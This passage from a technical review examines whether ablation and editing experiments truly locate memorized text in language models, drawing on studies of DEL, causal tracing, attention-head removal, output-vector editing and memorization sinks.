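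Arora and colleagues found that a minor training setting can change how two methods compare. They ranked individual feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as addition and counting in months. Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a mask, did worse than integrated gradients on compactness when a small constant in the Adam optimizer had its usual value ($10^{-8}$). Raising the constant to $10^{-2}$ closed the gap, because the optimizer then kept more information about the sizes of the gradients. The model and tasks stayed the same, so when a learned mask does worse than a gradient method, its training settings may be the reason.

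## Does lost reproduction prove that the right place was found?

DEL and similar tests rely on a short argument:

1. The experimenters removed certain components from the model.
2. The model no longer reproduces the sequence.
3. Therefore those components stored the sequence.

If a model stops reproducing a sequence after some components are removed, that alone doesn't prove the sequence was stored in them. Removing them may change how the other components work. The model may still produce the sequence under other conditions, and removing different components might have had the same effect. A model can also need a component to produce a text even if the text isn't stored there.

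### Edits that work in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they tested whether editing a fact works best in the layer where the model appears to store it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 percent. The experimenter then copies the original internal state of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. A large recovery means those layers carry information about the fact.

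The experiment changed facts with ROME, an editing method that rewrites the output matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Edits generally did not work better for facts with a strong tracing effect in the edited layer, as they should have if tracing shows where a fact is stored. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

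One reason may be that nearly every edit succeeded. ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the possible change on average in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is closer to removing a memorized sequence. Across all of them, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variance. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

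Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where even a comparison with random components was misleading. They studied an earlier method for making Alpaca-7B's answers more truthful. It selects the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separate true from false answers, then adds a fixed vector to each. This worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which looks like good evidence of localization.

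Then they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and the random sets often did as well as the chosen one. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these worked about as well as an edit to the whole model, and none of the five had looked promising in the original search. The chosen heads had an advantage in the first comparison because the method computed its fixed vectors from the same activations it had used to choose those heads.

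### How much freedom does ablation have?

Chang and colleagues chose ablation for DEL partly because of the result on editing facts. In their view, ablation is so much more restricted than editing that it can erase a sequence only if the localization was right.

Editing allows much more freedom than ablation. DEL's larger ablation selects 82 of the 16,384 neurons in each of 31 layers of Pythia-6.9B. An editing method that could rewrite the output vectors of these neurons would have about ten million numbers to adjust, while ablation has none because it sets every selected neuron to zero.

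But there are still more than $10^{6{,}000}$ ways to choose the neurons, and some of them may stop the model from reproducing a passage without having much to do with where it is stored. Subnet and BalancedSubnet search for such combinations because they train their masks to destroy the sequence, whereas Slimming and Hard Concrete train theirs to keep it. The argument from limited freedom therefore supports the methods in DEL better than it supports masks trained for erasure.

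### Removing heads chosen for another reason

An experiment by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro more directly challenges the claim that erasing a memorized sequence requires locating it. They removed attention heads that the model didn't need for ordinary text, without using memorized sequences to choose them.

They gave every head a switch and trained the switches on Wikipedia text for 1,000 steps, with the model frozen. The training objective penalized each head left on and any loss above the intact model's. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random heads and averaged the results over five draws. The middle columns below show how many sequences each model continued exactly, for prefixes of 16, 32 and 50 tokens and continuations of the same length.

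| Model | Heads removed | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | None | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 | 10.08 |
| GPT2-XL | 729 unneeded | 315 | 473 | 1,103 | 9.16 |
| GPT2-XL | 729 random | 140 | 330 | 910 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 unneeded | 4,726 | 2,875 | 4,770 | 7.32 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 random | 5,365 | 4,326 | 4,661 | 18.30 |
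| Pythia-6.9B | None | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 unneeded | 4,221 | 3,500 | 4,202 | 6.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 random | 4,905 | 4,751 | 4,310 | 17.20 |

Without the 729 unneeded heads, GPT2-XL loses 94 percent of the memorized sequences at the shortest prefix and predicts Wikipedia text slightly better. The argument at the start of this section would therefore place the memorized text in those heads, even though they are 61 percent of all the model's heads and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose them without looking at any memorized sequences. The researchers also trained switches on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and got a different set of 558 heads. Removing those cut the number of reproduced sequences from 5,590 to 1,334. They conclude that memorization is spread across the attention layers rather than concentrated in a few critical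 heads.

The random heads show why an experiment needs more than one control. Removing random heads from GPT2-XL leaves 140 memorized sequences, while removing the unneeded heads leaves 315, so random removal works better if judged only by lost sequences. On the Pythia models, the two kinds of removal leave similar numbers at 16 and 50 tokens. The loss of sequences is therefore weak evidence of which heads matter for memorization. Perplexity clearly separates the two kinds of removal. However, a model with a perplexity of 146.82 can hardly write ordinary English, so it would fail to reproduce a memorized passage wherever the passage was stored.

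Removing an equal number of random heads mainly confirms that the unneeded heads matter less for ordinary text, which is how the researchers chose them. To learn whether these heads have a special role in memorization, researchers would have to compare them with other sets whose removal does equally little harm to ordinary text. If removing many of those sets also stopped reproduction, none of them could be called the location of the memorized sequence.

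The experiment has other limits. The researchers measured perplexity on separate passages from the same benchmark they had used to choose the heads, so the improvement may partly reflect a better fit to Wikipedia. They did not test broader abilities, such as answering factual questions. At least one set of random results for GPT2-XL is probably a copying error, because the counts (140, 330 and 910) are identical for the removal of 729 heads and of 558.

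#### What else changed in the model

Removing heads also changed how the remaining ones worked. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured each head's attention entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on one earlier token and high when it spreads its attention widely. On memorized text, the entropies of GPT2-XL's 1,200 heads added up to 1,528. After the removal, those of the remaining 471 heads added up to 1,664. Entropy can't be negative, so these 471 heads must have spread their attention more widely overall than before. The researchers suspect a ripple effect, in which the removal changes the input to later layers. The model may therefore have stopped reproducing the sequences partly because the remaining heads changed.

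The removal also made the model less certain, especially about memorized text. On memorized sequences, the average lead of the most probable token over the second most probable fell from 7.68 points in the intact GPT2-XL to 3.86. On other text, it fell only from 2.02 to 1.76. This is some evidence of an effect specific to memorization, but all these quantities changed together, and the researchers say they can't tell which caused which.

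Some of the text was evidently still in the model. GPT2-XL continued 6 percent of its sequences exactly when given a 16-token prefix and 23 percent when given a 50-token prefix, although the 50-token test also required a longer exact continuation. The model may have still been able to reproduce some text from a longer prefix when it no longer could from a shorter one. But the three tests didn't use identical sets of sequences, and the percentages for the Pythia models don't rise steadily with prefix length.

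### Needed for the text, but not storing it

A smaller and more selective ablation is better evidence, but it can still remove the wrong kind of component. Eichin and colleagues ranked the internal weights of Pythia-1B by how much they had contributed to learning 64 memorized sequences. Setting about 20,000 of the weights to zero, a fraction of 0.00002, stopped all exact reproduction. The loss on sequences the model had not memorized changed by less than 0.1.

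So the model depended on these weights for the memorized sequences and hardly at all for other text. But most of the weights were in attention layers, and in the smaller models one head was enough. The researchers' layer-by-layer results suggest that memorized sequences share a mechanism in a first-layer attention head, which forms early in training. If dozens of unrelated passages depend on the same head, it more likely helps retrieve them than stores each one.

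In the toy layer from the beginning of the report, ablating neuron 1 lowered the probability of "wood" to 12 percent. Suppose that neuron 1 is active only because an attention head passes on information about the earlier words. Removing the head then lowers the neuron's activation to zero and has the same effect on "wood", so we can't use that effect to determine which of the two contains the vector that favours "wood". If only the head is removed, that vector is still in the model, and any other signal that activates the neuron will bring the word back.

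*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that extract the answer. It hypothesizes that edits are more robust at the lookup stage, because editing only the extraction stage leaves knowledge in the model that someone could extract another way. Likewise, if an ablation only blocks the usual way of retrieving a memorized passage, a different prompt or further training may make the model reproduce it again.

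### When zeroing fails in the right place

A model that still reproduces the text without the chosen neurons also does not prove that the method chose the wrong ones. Hakimi and colleagues compared two treatments of the same neurons in OLMo-7B. One set their output vectors to zero, and the other, Output Vector Editing, rewrote these vectors to work against the memorized text.

Their localization method starts from one token of the suffix. It selects up to five feed-forward layers whose output scores that token highest relative to the layer's top-scoring token, and up to five neurons in each layer. It then keeps a neuron only if the token is among the 50 whose scores its output vector raises most or lowers most.

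The edit tries to reverse a neuron's support for the token and make it 20 times as strong, while leaving the scores of all other tokens alone. These aims conflict, so only a share $c$ of the requested change comes through. If the neuron supported the token before, its new contribution is

$$\text{new} = (1 - 21c) \times \text{old}$$

with its activation held fixed. When the researchers edited at the first suitable token of each suffix, $c$ averaged about 0.19.

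Suppose the memorized token leads its rival by 8 points, and one neuron accounts for 3 of them. Zeroing the neuron leaves a lead of 5 points, so the model still produces the token. With $c = 0.2$, rewriting changes the neuron's contribution from 3 to $3 \times (1 - 4.2) = -9.6$. The token then trails by 4.6 points, and the model produces a different one. Both treatments change the same neuron, which did support the memorized token, but only rewriting removes the text.

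The researchers tested 634 memorized passages, each with a suffix of 20 tokens. They changed vectors at either one token of the suffix or several, making at most five changes when they edited several. A passage counted as reproduced if the output overlapped closely enough with the true suffix. The table gives the share of passages that the model still reproduced with greedy decoding, and the share that it reproduced in at least one of 21 outputs.

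| Treatment | Tokens targeted | Greedy decoding | Any of 21 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located neurons set to zero | One | 68.61% | 86.91% |
| Located neurons rewritten | One | 41.01% | 63.56% |
| Random neurons rewritten | One | 99.68% | 99.84% |
| Located neurons set to zero | Several | 49.84% | 71.92% |
| Located neurons rewritten | Several | 14.51% | 24.45% |
| Random neurons rewritten | Several | 99.53% | 100% |

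In the lower half of the table, 71.92 percent of the passages are still recoverable after zeroing and 24.45 percent after rewriting. In nearly half of the cases, then, the neurons would have seemed unimportant in an ablation test but correctly located in an editing test. Zeroing so few neurons often fails to make a passage unrecoverable because other neurons act as backups.

The random control is weaker evidence than it seems because the edits to random neurons were mostly small. The size of an edit depends on how strongly a neuron already raises or lowers the target token. The located neurons had to affect that token strongly to pass the filter, but the random ones did not. The researchers found that the random edits left the model's predictions on other text practically unchanged, so it's no surprise that they also left the memorized text intact. Given what Wang and Veitch found with random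 heads, equally strong edits to random neurons might have worked much better. The researchers also didn't test setting random neurons to zero, so the ablation results have no matching control.

The advantage of rewriting over zeroing doesn't hold for every model. With one token targeted, rewriting left 82.33 percent of passages recoverable in Llama2-7B, and zeroing left 93.33 percent. In OLMo-1B, however, rewriting left 98.54 percent and zeroing 97.56 percent. The localization method found no neurons to change for 43 percent of the passages in that model.

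### When does a sequence count as lost?

Whether an ablation counts as successful also depends on how the experimenters test for the text. A single wrong token hardly affects the score under teacher forcing, but under greedy decoding with exact matching it makes the whole passage count as erased, even though the passage may still be easy to recover. If the correct token keeps a 30 percent chance at that position and the tester draws 15 random outputs, the probability that at least one contains it is $1 - 0.7^{15} \approx 99.5$ percent, and from there the model can continue to the end of the passage.

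Teacher forcing is a poor way to show that a model has memorized a passage. Of the 6,831 candidates that Hakimi and colleagues found with it, only 634 still counted as memorized when OLMo-7B generated the continuation itself, and the model reproduced 336 exactly. Half of all the candidates diverged from the original text after two tokens or fewer.

A large drop in teacher-forced accuracy, which DEL measures, is more convincing evidence that a passage is gone than a failed exact match, because accuracy falls far only if many tokens are lost. When Hard Concrete lowers accuracy on a passage to 42 percent, most of the passage has become hard to predict, at least from the original prefix.

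Exact matching can make an edit look far more successful than it is, because it misses near-copies, which may be no better than exact copies for a copyright holder. Hakimi and colleagues also edited at a single token, chosen to let through as much of the requested change as possible. Only 5.21 percent of the passages then appeared exactly in any of the 21 outputs, but 50.00 percent appeared in nearly the same words.

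The 21 outputs are one from greedy decoding, five from beam search (which follows the five most probable continuations in parallel) and 15 random samples. The additional outputs can change which method looks best. With greedy decoding alone, REVS, an earlier editing method, did slightly better than rewriting at several tokens, leaving 12.62 percent of the passages recoverable compared with 14.51 percent. Over all 21 outputs, REVS left 32.02 percent and rewriting 24.45 percent. When the researchers increased the number of outputs to 76 on a smaller set of 100 passages, the share recovered rose from 28 to 42 percent for REVS and from 25 to 29 percent for rewriting.

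In one case, Hakimi and colleagues had edited the model to end its text instead of continuing a passage from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Greedy decoding stopped at once, as intended, but one of the five beams in beam search contained all 20 tokens of the suffix. Failing to reproduce a passage, even many times, does not prove that it is gone from the model, and they acknowledge that this applies to their own results.

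### Controls for a sound test

The studies in this section each used some of the controls that would rule out other explanations, but none used all of them.

| Control | DEL | Attention-head removal | Output Vector Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of random components | Yes | Yes | Yes, but rewritten, not zeroed |
| Random components that do equal damage to ordinary text | No | No | No |
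| Other memorized sequences must survive | Yes | No | No |
| Model writes the suffix by itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several ways of generating the suffix | No | No | Yes |
| Further training on other text | No | No | No |

A random removal is a fair comparison only if it damages the model as much as the targeted removal does, and removing the same number of components doesn't ensure this. In DEL, removing random neurons has almost no effect, so the comparison shows only that the chosen neurons do something. In the attention-head experiment, removing random heads severely damages the model. An experimenter could instead keep removing random components until perplexity has risen as much as it did after the targeted removal. If the model still reproduces the sequence at that point, the targeted components have a role in reproducing it that general damage can't explain.

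Perplexity on ordinary text can miss some of that damage. When Hakimi and colleagues rewrote neurons at several tokens, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by only about 0.001. But on other sentences where the correct next word was one of the targeted tokens, the edits spoiled 19.31 percent of the predictions that had been right before, compared with 4.65 percent when they zeroed the same neurons. A good control therefore includes other text where the correct next words also appear in the memorized passage.

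An evaluation should also include text that is equally predictable but not memorized. Models predict memorized passages with unusually high confidence, so an ablation that disrupts all confident predictions could look like one that targets memorization. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro list this comparison as future work.

Further training can show whether an intervention removed a text or only blocked access to it. Boglioni and colleagues tested unlearning methods this way, using models with personal data in known weights. After using each method to remove the data of 100 invented people, they trained the model briefly on questions and answers about other people. They then prompted it 200 times and counted the people among the 100 whose data it produced again.

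SimNPO, the best of the established methods, had suppressed the email addresses almost as well as a method restricted to the correct weights, even though its changes were barely more concentrated in those weights than elsewhere. After the further training, more of the addresses returned with SimNPO than with the restricted method, and a large share returned with the other two established methods. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the suppression lasted as well with SimNPO as with the restricted method, so lasting suppression doesn't prove that a method changed the right weights.

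The same test would work for ablation. An experimenter could hold the selected neurons at zero while training the rest of the model on text unrelated to the passage. The new text can't teach the model the passage, so if the model began to reproduce the passage again, the remaining weights must still have held it.

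## When other text is damaged too, is the method or the model responsible?

In DEL, the methods that erased most of a target also damaged other memorized text, and Chang and colleagues' confusion matrices showed that the damage fell mainly on related passages. The method may be picking some neurons that other text needs and the target doesn't. Or the model may use the same neurons for the target and for other text, in which case no selection could erase one without harming the other.

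More formally, let $F(S)$ be the forgetting of the target after ablating a set of neurons $S$, and $D(S)$ the damage to everything else. Under imprecise selection, some set has a high $F$ and a low $D$, but the method returned a different one. Under shared storage, no such set exists. A single good set would refute shared storage for that passage, but no number of bad sets can prove it, because nobody can try them all. The evidence for shared storage therefore has to be indirect. The two explanations make different predictions:

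| Experiment | Imprecise selection | Shared storage |
|---|---|---|
| Add other text to the method's objective | Damage falls sharply | Damage falls little |
| Compare several methods | Different texts suffer | The same texts suffer |
| Erase text unlike anything else | About as much damage as usual | Little damage |
| Use a model built to store passages separately | Damage continues | Damage disappears |

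Earlier results bear on the first two rows. BalancedSubnet, whose objective includes ordinary text, raised perplexity far less than Subnet. Much of the damage to ordinary text therefore came from the method. The confusion matrices looked similar across methods, which suggests that related passages share storage. But all those methods score neurons on the target alone, so the similarity could also come from an error they have in common.

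### Stories and random tokens

For the third row, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, compared removing natural text with removing random text. They trained a 344-million-parameter GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one version of the training data, 100 stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, they attached random tokens, called canaries, to 100 stories and repeated each of those stories 128 times. Both versions also contained 20,000 stories that appeared only once.

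They then ran Hard Concrete and integrated gradients using DEL's code and varied the share of neurons they ablated in each layer. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on the repeated sequences and damage by the rise in loss on stories held out from training.

Both methods did more damage to other text when removing stories than when removing canaries. The difference was largest for integrated gradients, which was highly effective on canaries but performed poorly on stories. Its success on canaries shows that the model stores such text in a fairly separate location. If a method does a lot of damage while removing a random string, the method is probably responsible.

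The result for stories is harder to interpret. The repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 training sequences, or 39 percent, so the model must have learned much of its English from them. A model trained without the repetitions did worse on held-out stories. Memorized text and general ability probably overlap much more in this model than in one trained on the whole web.

The damage measure also treats the two kinds of text differently, because held-out stories resemble the repeated stories but not the canaries. A method that wrongly selects neurons for similar text would therefore show more damage for repeated stories than for canaries, even if it were equally imprecise on both. Neither method uses ordinary text when it selects neurons. The experiment makes shared storage likely for natural text in this small model, but it can't show how much damage a better method would have avoided.

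### Why training might mix the two

Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect shared storage. In a two-layer linear network, training with very small steps from a suitable starting point ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. They prove that this solution doesn't keep a natural memorized example fully separate from general features, even when the network could do so.

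A simpler model with three features shows why. Feature $u$ occurs only in the memorized passage, while $g_1$ and $g_2$ are general. The passage activates $u$ and $g_1$ and needs an output of 2. Ordinary text activates $g_1$ and $g_2$ and needs an output of 1. The weights must therefore satisfy

$$w_u + w_1 = 2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

| Solution | Weights $(w_u, w_1, w_2)$ | Passage | Ordinary text | Sum of squares |
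|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage never seen | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passage stored separately | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Smallest weights | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Training is biased toward the solution in the last row, which stores part of the passage in a general weight. Setting $w_u$ to zero then lowers the passage's output only to 1, twice what it would be if the model had never seen the passage. Setting $w_1$ to zero as well erases the passage but also lowers the output for ordinary text from 1 to 0.

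A random string might activate only $u$. The smallest weights would then be (2, 0.5, 0.5), and setting $w_u$ to zero would erase the string without damaging other text.

The theorem covers one repeated example in a linear network, under several assumptions about the data. It rules out complete separation but doesn't quantify how much of a passage is stored in general features, the amount that matters for an ablation in a real model.

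### Damage after a perfect selection

Ablation can harm performance on other text even when memorized text has known neurons of its own. Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons in each feed-forward layer into two groups, and updated one group's weights only on repeated stories and the other's only on all other text. Switching off the group updated on repeated stories still raised the loss on held-out stories, and by more as training went on.

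This happens because both groups are active on all text, even though each learns from only part of it. Suppose a score should be 1 on ordinary text, and the memorization neurons happen to add 0.3 to it. The general neurons learn to add the remaining 0.7. Switching off the memorization neurons then lowers the score to 0.7, even though those neurons learned nothing from ordinary text.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that such a gap arises in a simplified linear version. After $N$ further training steps with learning rate $\gamma$, their lower bound on the gap is proportional to $N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N$. The damage kept growing in the experiment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the bound rises for about $1/\gamma$ steps and then falls.

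This kind of damage comes from removing neurons that the rest of the model has adapted to. Neither explanation fits it, since the method selected the right neurons and the model stores the sequence separately from other text. Mean ablation might prevent some of it, because the constant 0.3 in the example would remain. Some of the damage that DEL recorded may be of this kind.

### A model with a known location

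Ghosal and colleagues mainly propose a training method that avoids this problem. In their small model, 70 percent of the feed-forward neurons are active on every sequence. The other 30 percent form a pool of "memorization sinks". Each sequence has an identification number that determines which 30 percent of the pool is active, so a repeated story always trains the same sinks. Each sink is off for most other sequences, so they rarely overwrite what it has learned, and the rest of the model can't come to depend on it.

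After training, the researchers switched off all the sinks. The loss on repeated stories rose to about 66 percent of its level in a model that had not memorized them, while the loss on held-out stories stayed close to its level under ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and held-out stories. Models can therefore store memorized text largely separately, even when it is natural text, though ordinary training may not lead them to do so.

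Such a model could serve as a positive control for localization methods, because it is built to store memorized text in a known location that a good method should find. If Hard Concrete selected the right sinks in this model but still did a lot of damage in ordinary models, shared storage would become the better explanation for that damage. If it missed the sinks, we could infer little about how models store text from the damage it does elsewhere.

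The small model has 24 layers with 4,096 feed-forward neurons each. In each layer, a story would have about 369 sinks, and another 2,867 neurons would always be on. The test should rank only these 3,236 active neurons, because otherwise a method could gain credit for avoiding sinks that are switched off. Random selection would then have a precision of about 11 percent.

The answer key would be imperfect because some memorization remains in the shared neurons, as the 66 percent figure shows. Any two stories would also have about 30 percent of their randomly chosen sinks in common, so removing one story's sinks could damage another. The control would be a better test of whether a method can separate memorized text from general language than of whether it can separate one passage from another.

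No one seems to have published this test. Ghosal and colleagues ran the localization methods only on models trained in the ordinary way. Their project page for *Memorization Sinks* lists, as future work, removing one sequence while preserving others.

### Passages that a model can guess

Some passages may have nothing specific to locate. *Guess or Recall?* examines 64-token passages whose second half Pythia models reproduce exactly from the first. It calls a passage guessed if the first half largely determines the second, for instance because the text repeats itself or follows a template, and recalled otherwise. It concludes that a significant proportion of these passages are guessed.

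To check whether the division reflects something inside the models, the researchers trained image-style classifiers on the models' attention patterns. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were at least 89 out of 100 for each of the three classes (guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages). An earlier four-class scheme scored only 64.7 on its worst class. But repeated text produces diagonal lines in attention patterns, and the definition of a guessed passage relies partly on repetition, so the classifiers may have recognized the form of the text rather than a separate way of storing it.

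The classifiers relied mainly on lower layers for guessed passages and on the last layers for recalled ones. This fits poorly with Eichin and colleagues' finding that the learning of memorized text is concentrated in lower layers even when code and repetitive passages are excluded. The two results could both be right, since Eichin and colleagues measured how training changes weights, while the classifiers used attention patterns. For now, the layers involved in a passage are not a reliable sign of which class it belongs to.

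*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) provides more direct evidence of guessing. The paper examines sequences that Pythia-6.9B reproduced although they appeared to be rare in its training data. In some cases, a version of the model saved before the sequence came up in training could already produce it. Of the sequences examined, 54 percent followed templates, 17 percent continued a pattern such as a list of numbers, 21 percent were variants of other texts, and 8 percent combined common patterns.

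For guessed passages, the model is responsible for the damage. Reproducing these passages requires general abilities such as copying or counting, so an ablation that stops the model from reproducing them should also harm other text that needs those abilities. A benchmark should exclude these passages or score them separately so that it doesn't penalize a method for this damage. DEL's filter against repetitive suffixes removes only the simplest cases, since a long template can pass it.

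A benchmark could also allow for tokens that a model would have guessed anyway. If $a$ is accuracy before the ablation, $a'$ accuracy afterwards and $a_0$ the accuracy of a similar model that never saw the passage, then the share of memorization removed is

$$\frac{a - a'}{a - a_0}$$

Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy on a passage from 100 to 60 percent. If the comparison model gets 50 percent of the tokens right, the ablation has removed 80 percent of what the model memorized, but if the comparison model gets only 10 percent right, the figure is 44 percent. Earlier checkpoints of Pythia could sometimes serve as the comparison model, if they were saved before any copy of the passage appeared in training.

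### Ordinary language inside memorized text

A recalled passage contains some tokens that a model could predict without having seen the passage. To measure this, Huang and colleagues further trained two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint on nearly the same data. Only one copy's data included new passages, taken from web pages published after the original training data was collected. In the 160-million-parameter model, the copy that never saw the passages correctly predicted about 25 percent of the tokens the other copy had memorized. The share may be higher for normal prose, because the sample included passages whose tokens the researchers had shuffled.

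They then asked how the model produces the other 75 percent. They copied internal states from the model that had memorized a passage into the one that hadn't, and checked whether the second model now produced the next memorized token. For each layer, they compared three success rates. In $p_{\text{in}}$, the unexposed model's own feed-forward block receives the copied input. In $p_{\text{out}}$, the researchers copy the block's output as well, so its weights play no part. The baseline $p_{\text{none}}$ leaves the block's input and output uncopied. The share of the block's effect that the unexposed weights can reproduce is

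$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

For example, success rates of 40, 60 and 10 percent would give an $R$ of $30/50$, or 60 percent. The researchers did the same for attention. In most layers $R$ was above 50 percent, so weights that had never learned the passage could produce more than half of the effect. In a few low layers $R$ was around 30 percent, and Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store memorized information.

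They conclude that memorized text is intertwined with general language ability and will be very hard to remove without harming the model. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The two models started from the same checkpoint, so most of their weights would function similarly in any case. An ablation needs to find the part that differs, and a whole-layer measure can't show whether that part is spread over thousands of neurons or limited to a few. The effect also extended only to the next token or two. No single-layer intervention made the unexposed model regularly produce four memorized tokens in a row.

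The models generally memorized less of the shuffled passages than of the originals, which suggests that general language ability helps a model to memorize. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* that pattern recognition drives memorization. Together with the TinyStories experiment, these findings suggest that natural text is both easier to memorize and harder to remove because the model can build it largely from what it has already learned.

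Huang and colleagues also tested removal methods on GPT-Neo 125M with altered prompts. After neuron pruning, the model matched an average of 4 of the 50 suffix tokens when given the original prefix, and up to 14 when the prefix was lengthened or shortened. It also often repeated itself on the altered prompts. Two retraining methods removed less, leaving the model able to reproduce 22 percent of the passages in full from the original prompts and 56 percent from altered ones. If the model stored memorized passages and other text in the same weights, removal would either be incomplete or damage the model, but imprecise methods would have the same result.

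### Separate from ordinary text, but not from each other?

Stoehr and colleagues found in 2024 that a more selective intervention can reduce the damage. They retrained GPT-Neo 125M to make a memorized paragraph less likely while keeping the model's predictions on other paragraphs the same. Changing only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients for this combined goal removed more of the memorized text and did less damage than changing all the weights. Changing a random 0.1 percent didn't work.

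They still found it difficult to leave the other paragraphs unchanged, but their test was very strict. The test counted how many tokens the model repeated from its earlier continuation before the first difference, so a harmless change of wording at the third token would count as a loss of 48 out of 50 tokens. Some of the damage they recorded may therefore have been an equally good continuation. *Guess or Recall?* found that 54 percent of the samples in their dataset were code, so their results may not apply to prose.

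In 2026, Eichin and colleagues zeroed a small set of weights in Pythia-1B and stopped it from reciting memorized passages, with little effect on other text. Because the passages were mostly natural English, this is the strongest challenge to the idea that memorized prose is inseparable from general language. The set has high $F$ and low $D$, at least for the passages as a group. They found similarly effective small sets in the other models they tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. But if these weights only help retrieve the passages, the passages themselves could still be stored in weights that general language uses.

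Average loss can also change little even when particular abilities are damaged. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an overview of the work by Merullo and colleagues, reports that arithmetic depends partly on the same directions in the weights as memorized text, while some other abilities work well without them.

The evidence for sharing is stronger among memorized passages. Eichin and colleagues found that often-repeated passages had similar effects on the lower attention layers during training, which suggests a common mechanism. Merullo and colleagues trained a mask to erase some memorized passages, and it also erased nearly all the others from the same source. If memorized passages share a retrieval mechanism, a method could select exactly the right weights for one passage and still erase another.

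But no one has shown that this damage is unavoidable. Nothing in the DEL methods discouraged damage to related passages, and the training objective for Merullo and colleagues' mask protected only ordinary text. A mask trained to erase one address while preserving the others would be a much better test. If it succeeded, and also preserved addresses left out of training, the earlier methods would be responsible for the damage. If it failed even with many neurons or weights to choose from, shared storage in the model would be the more likely explanation.
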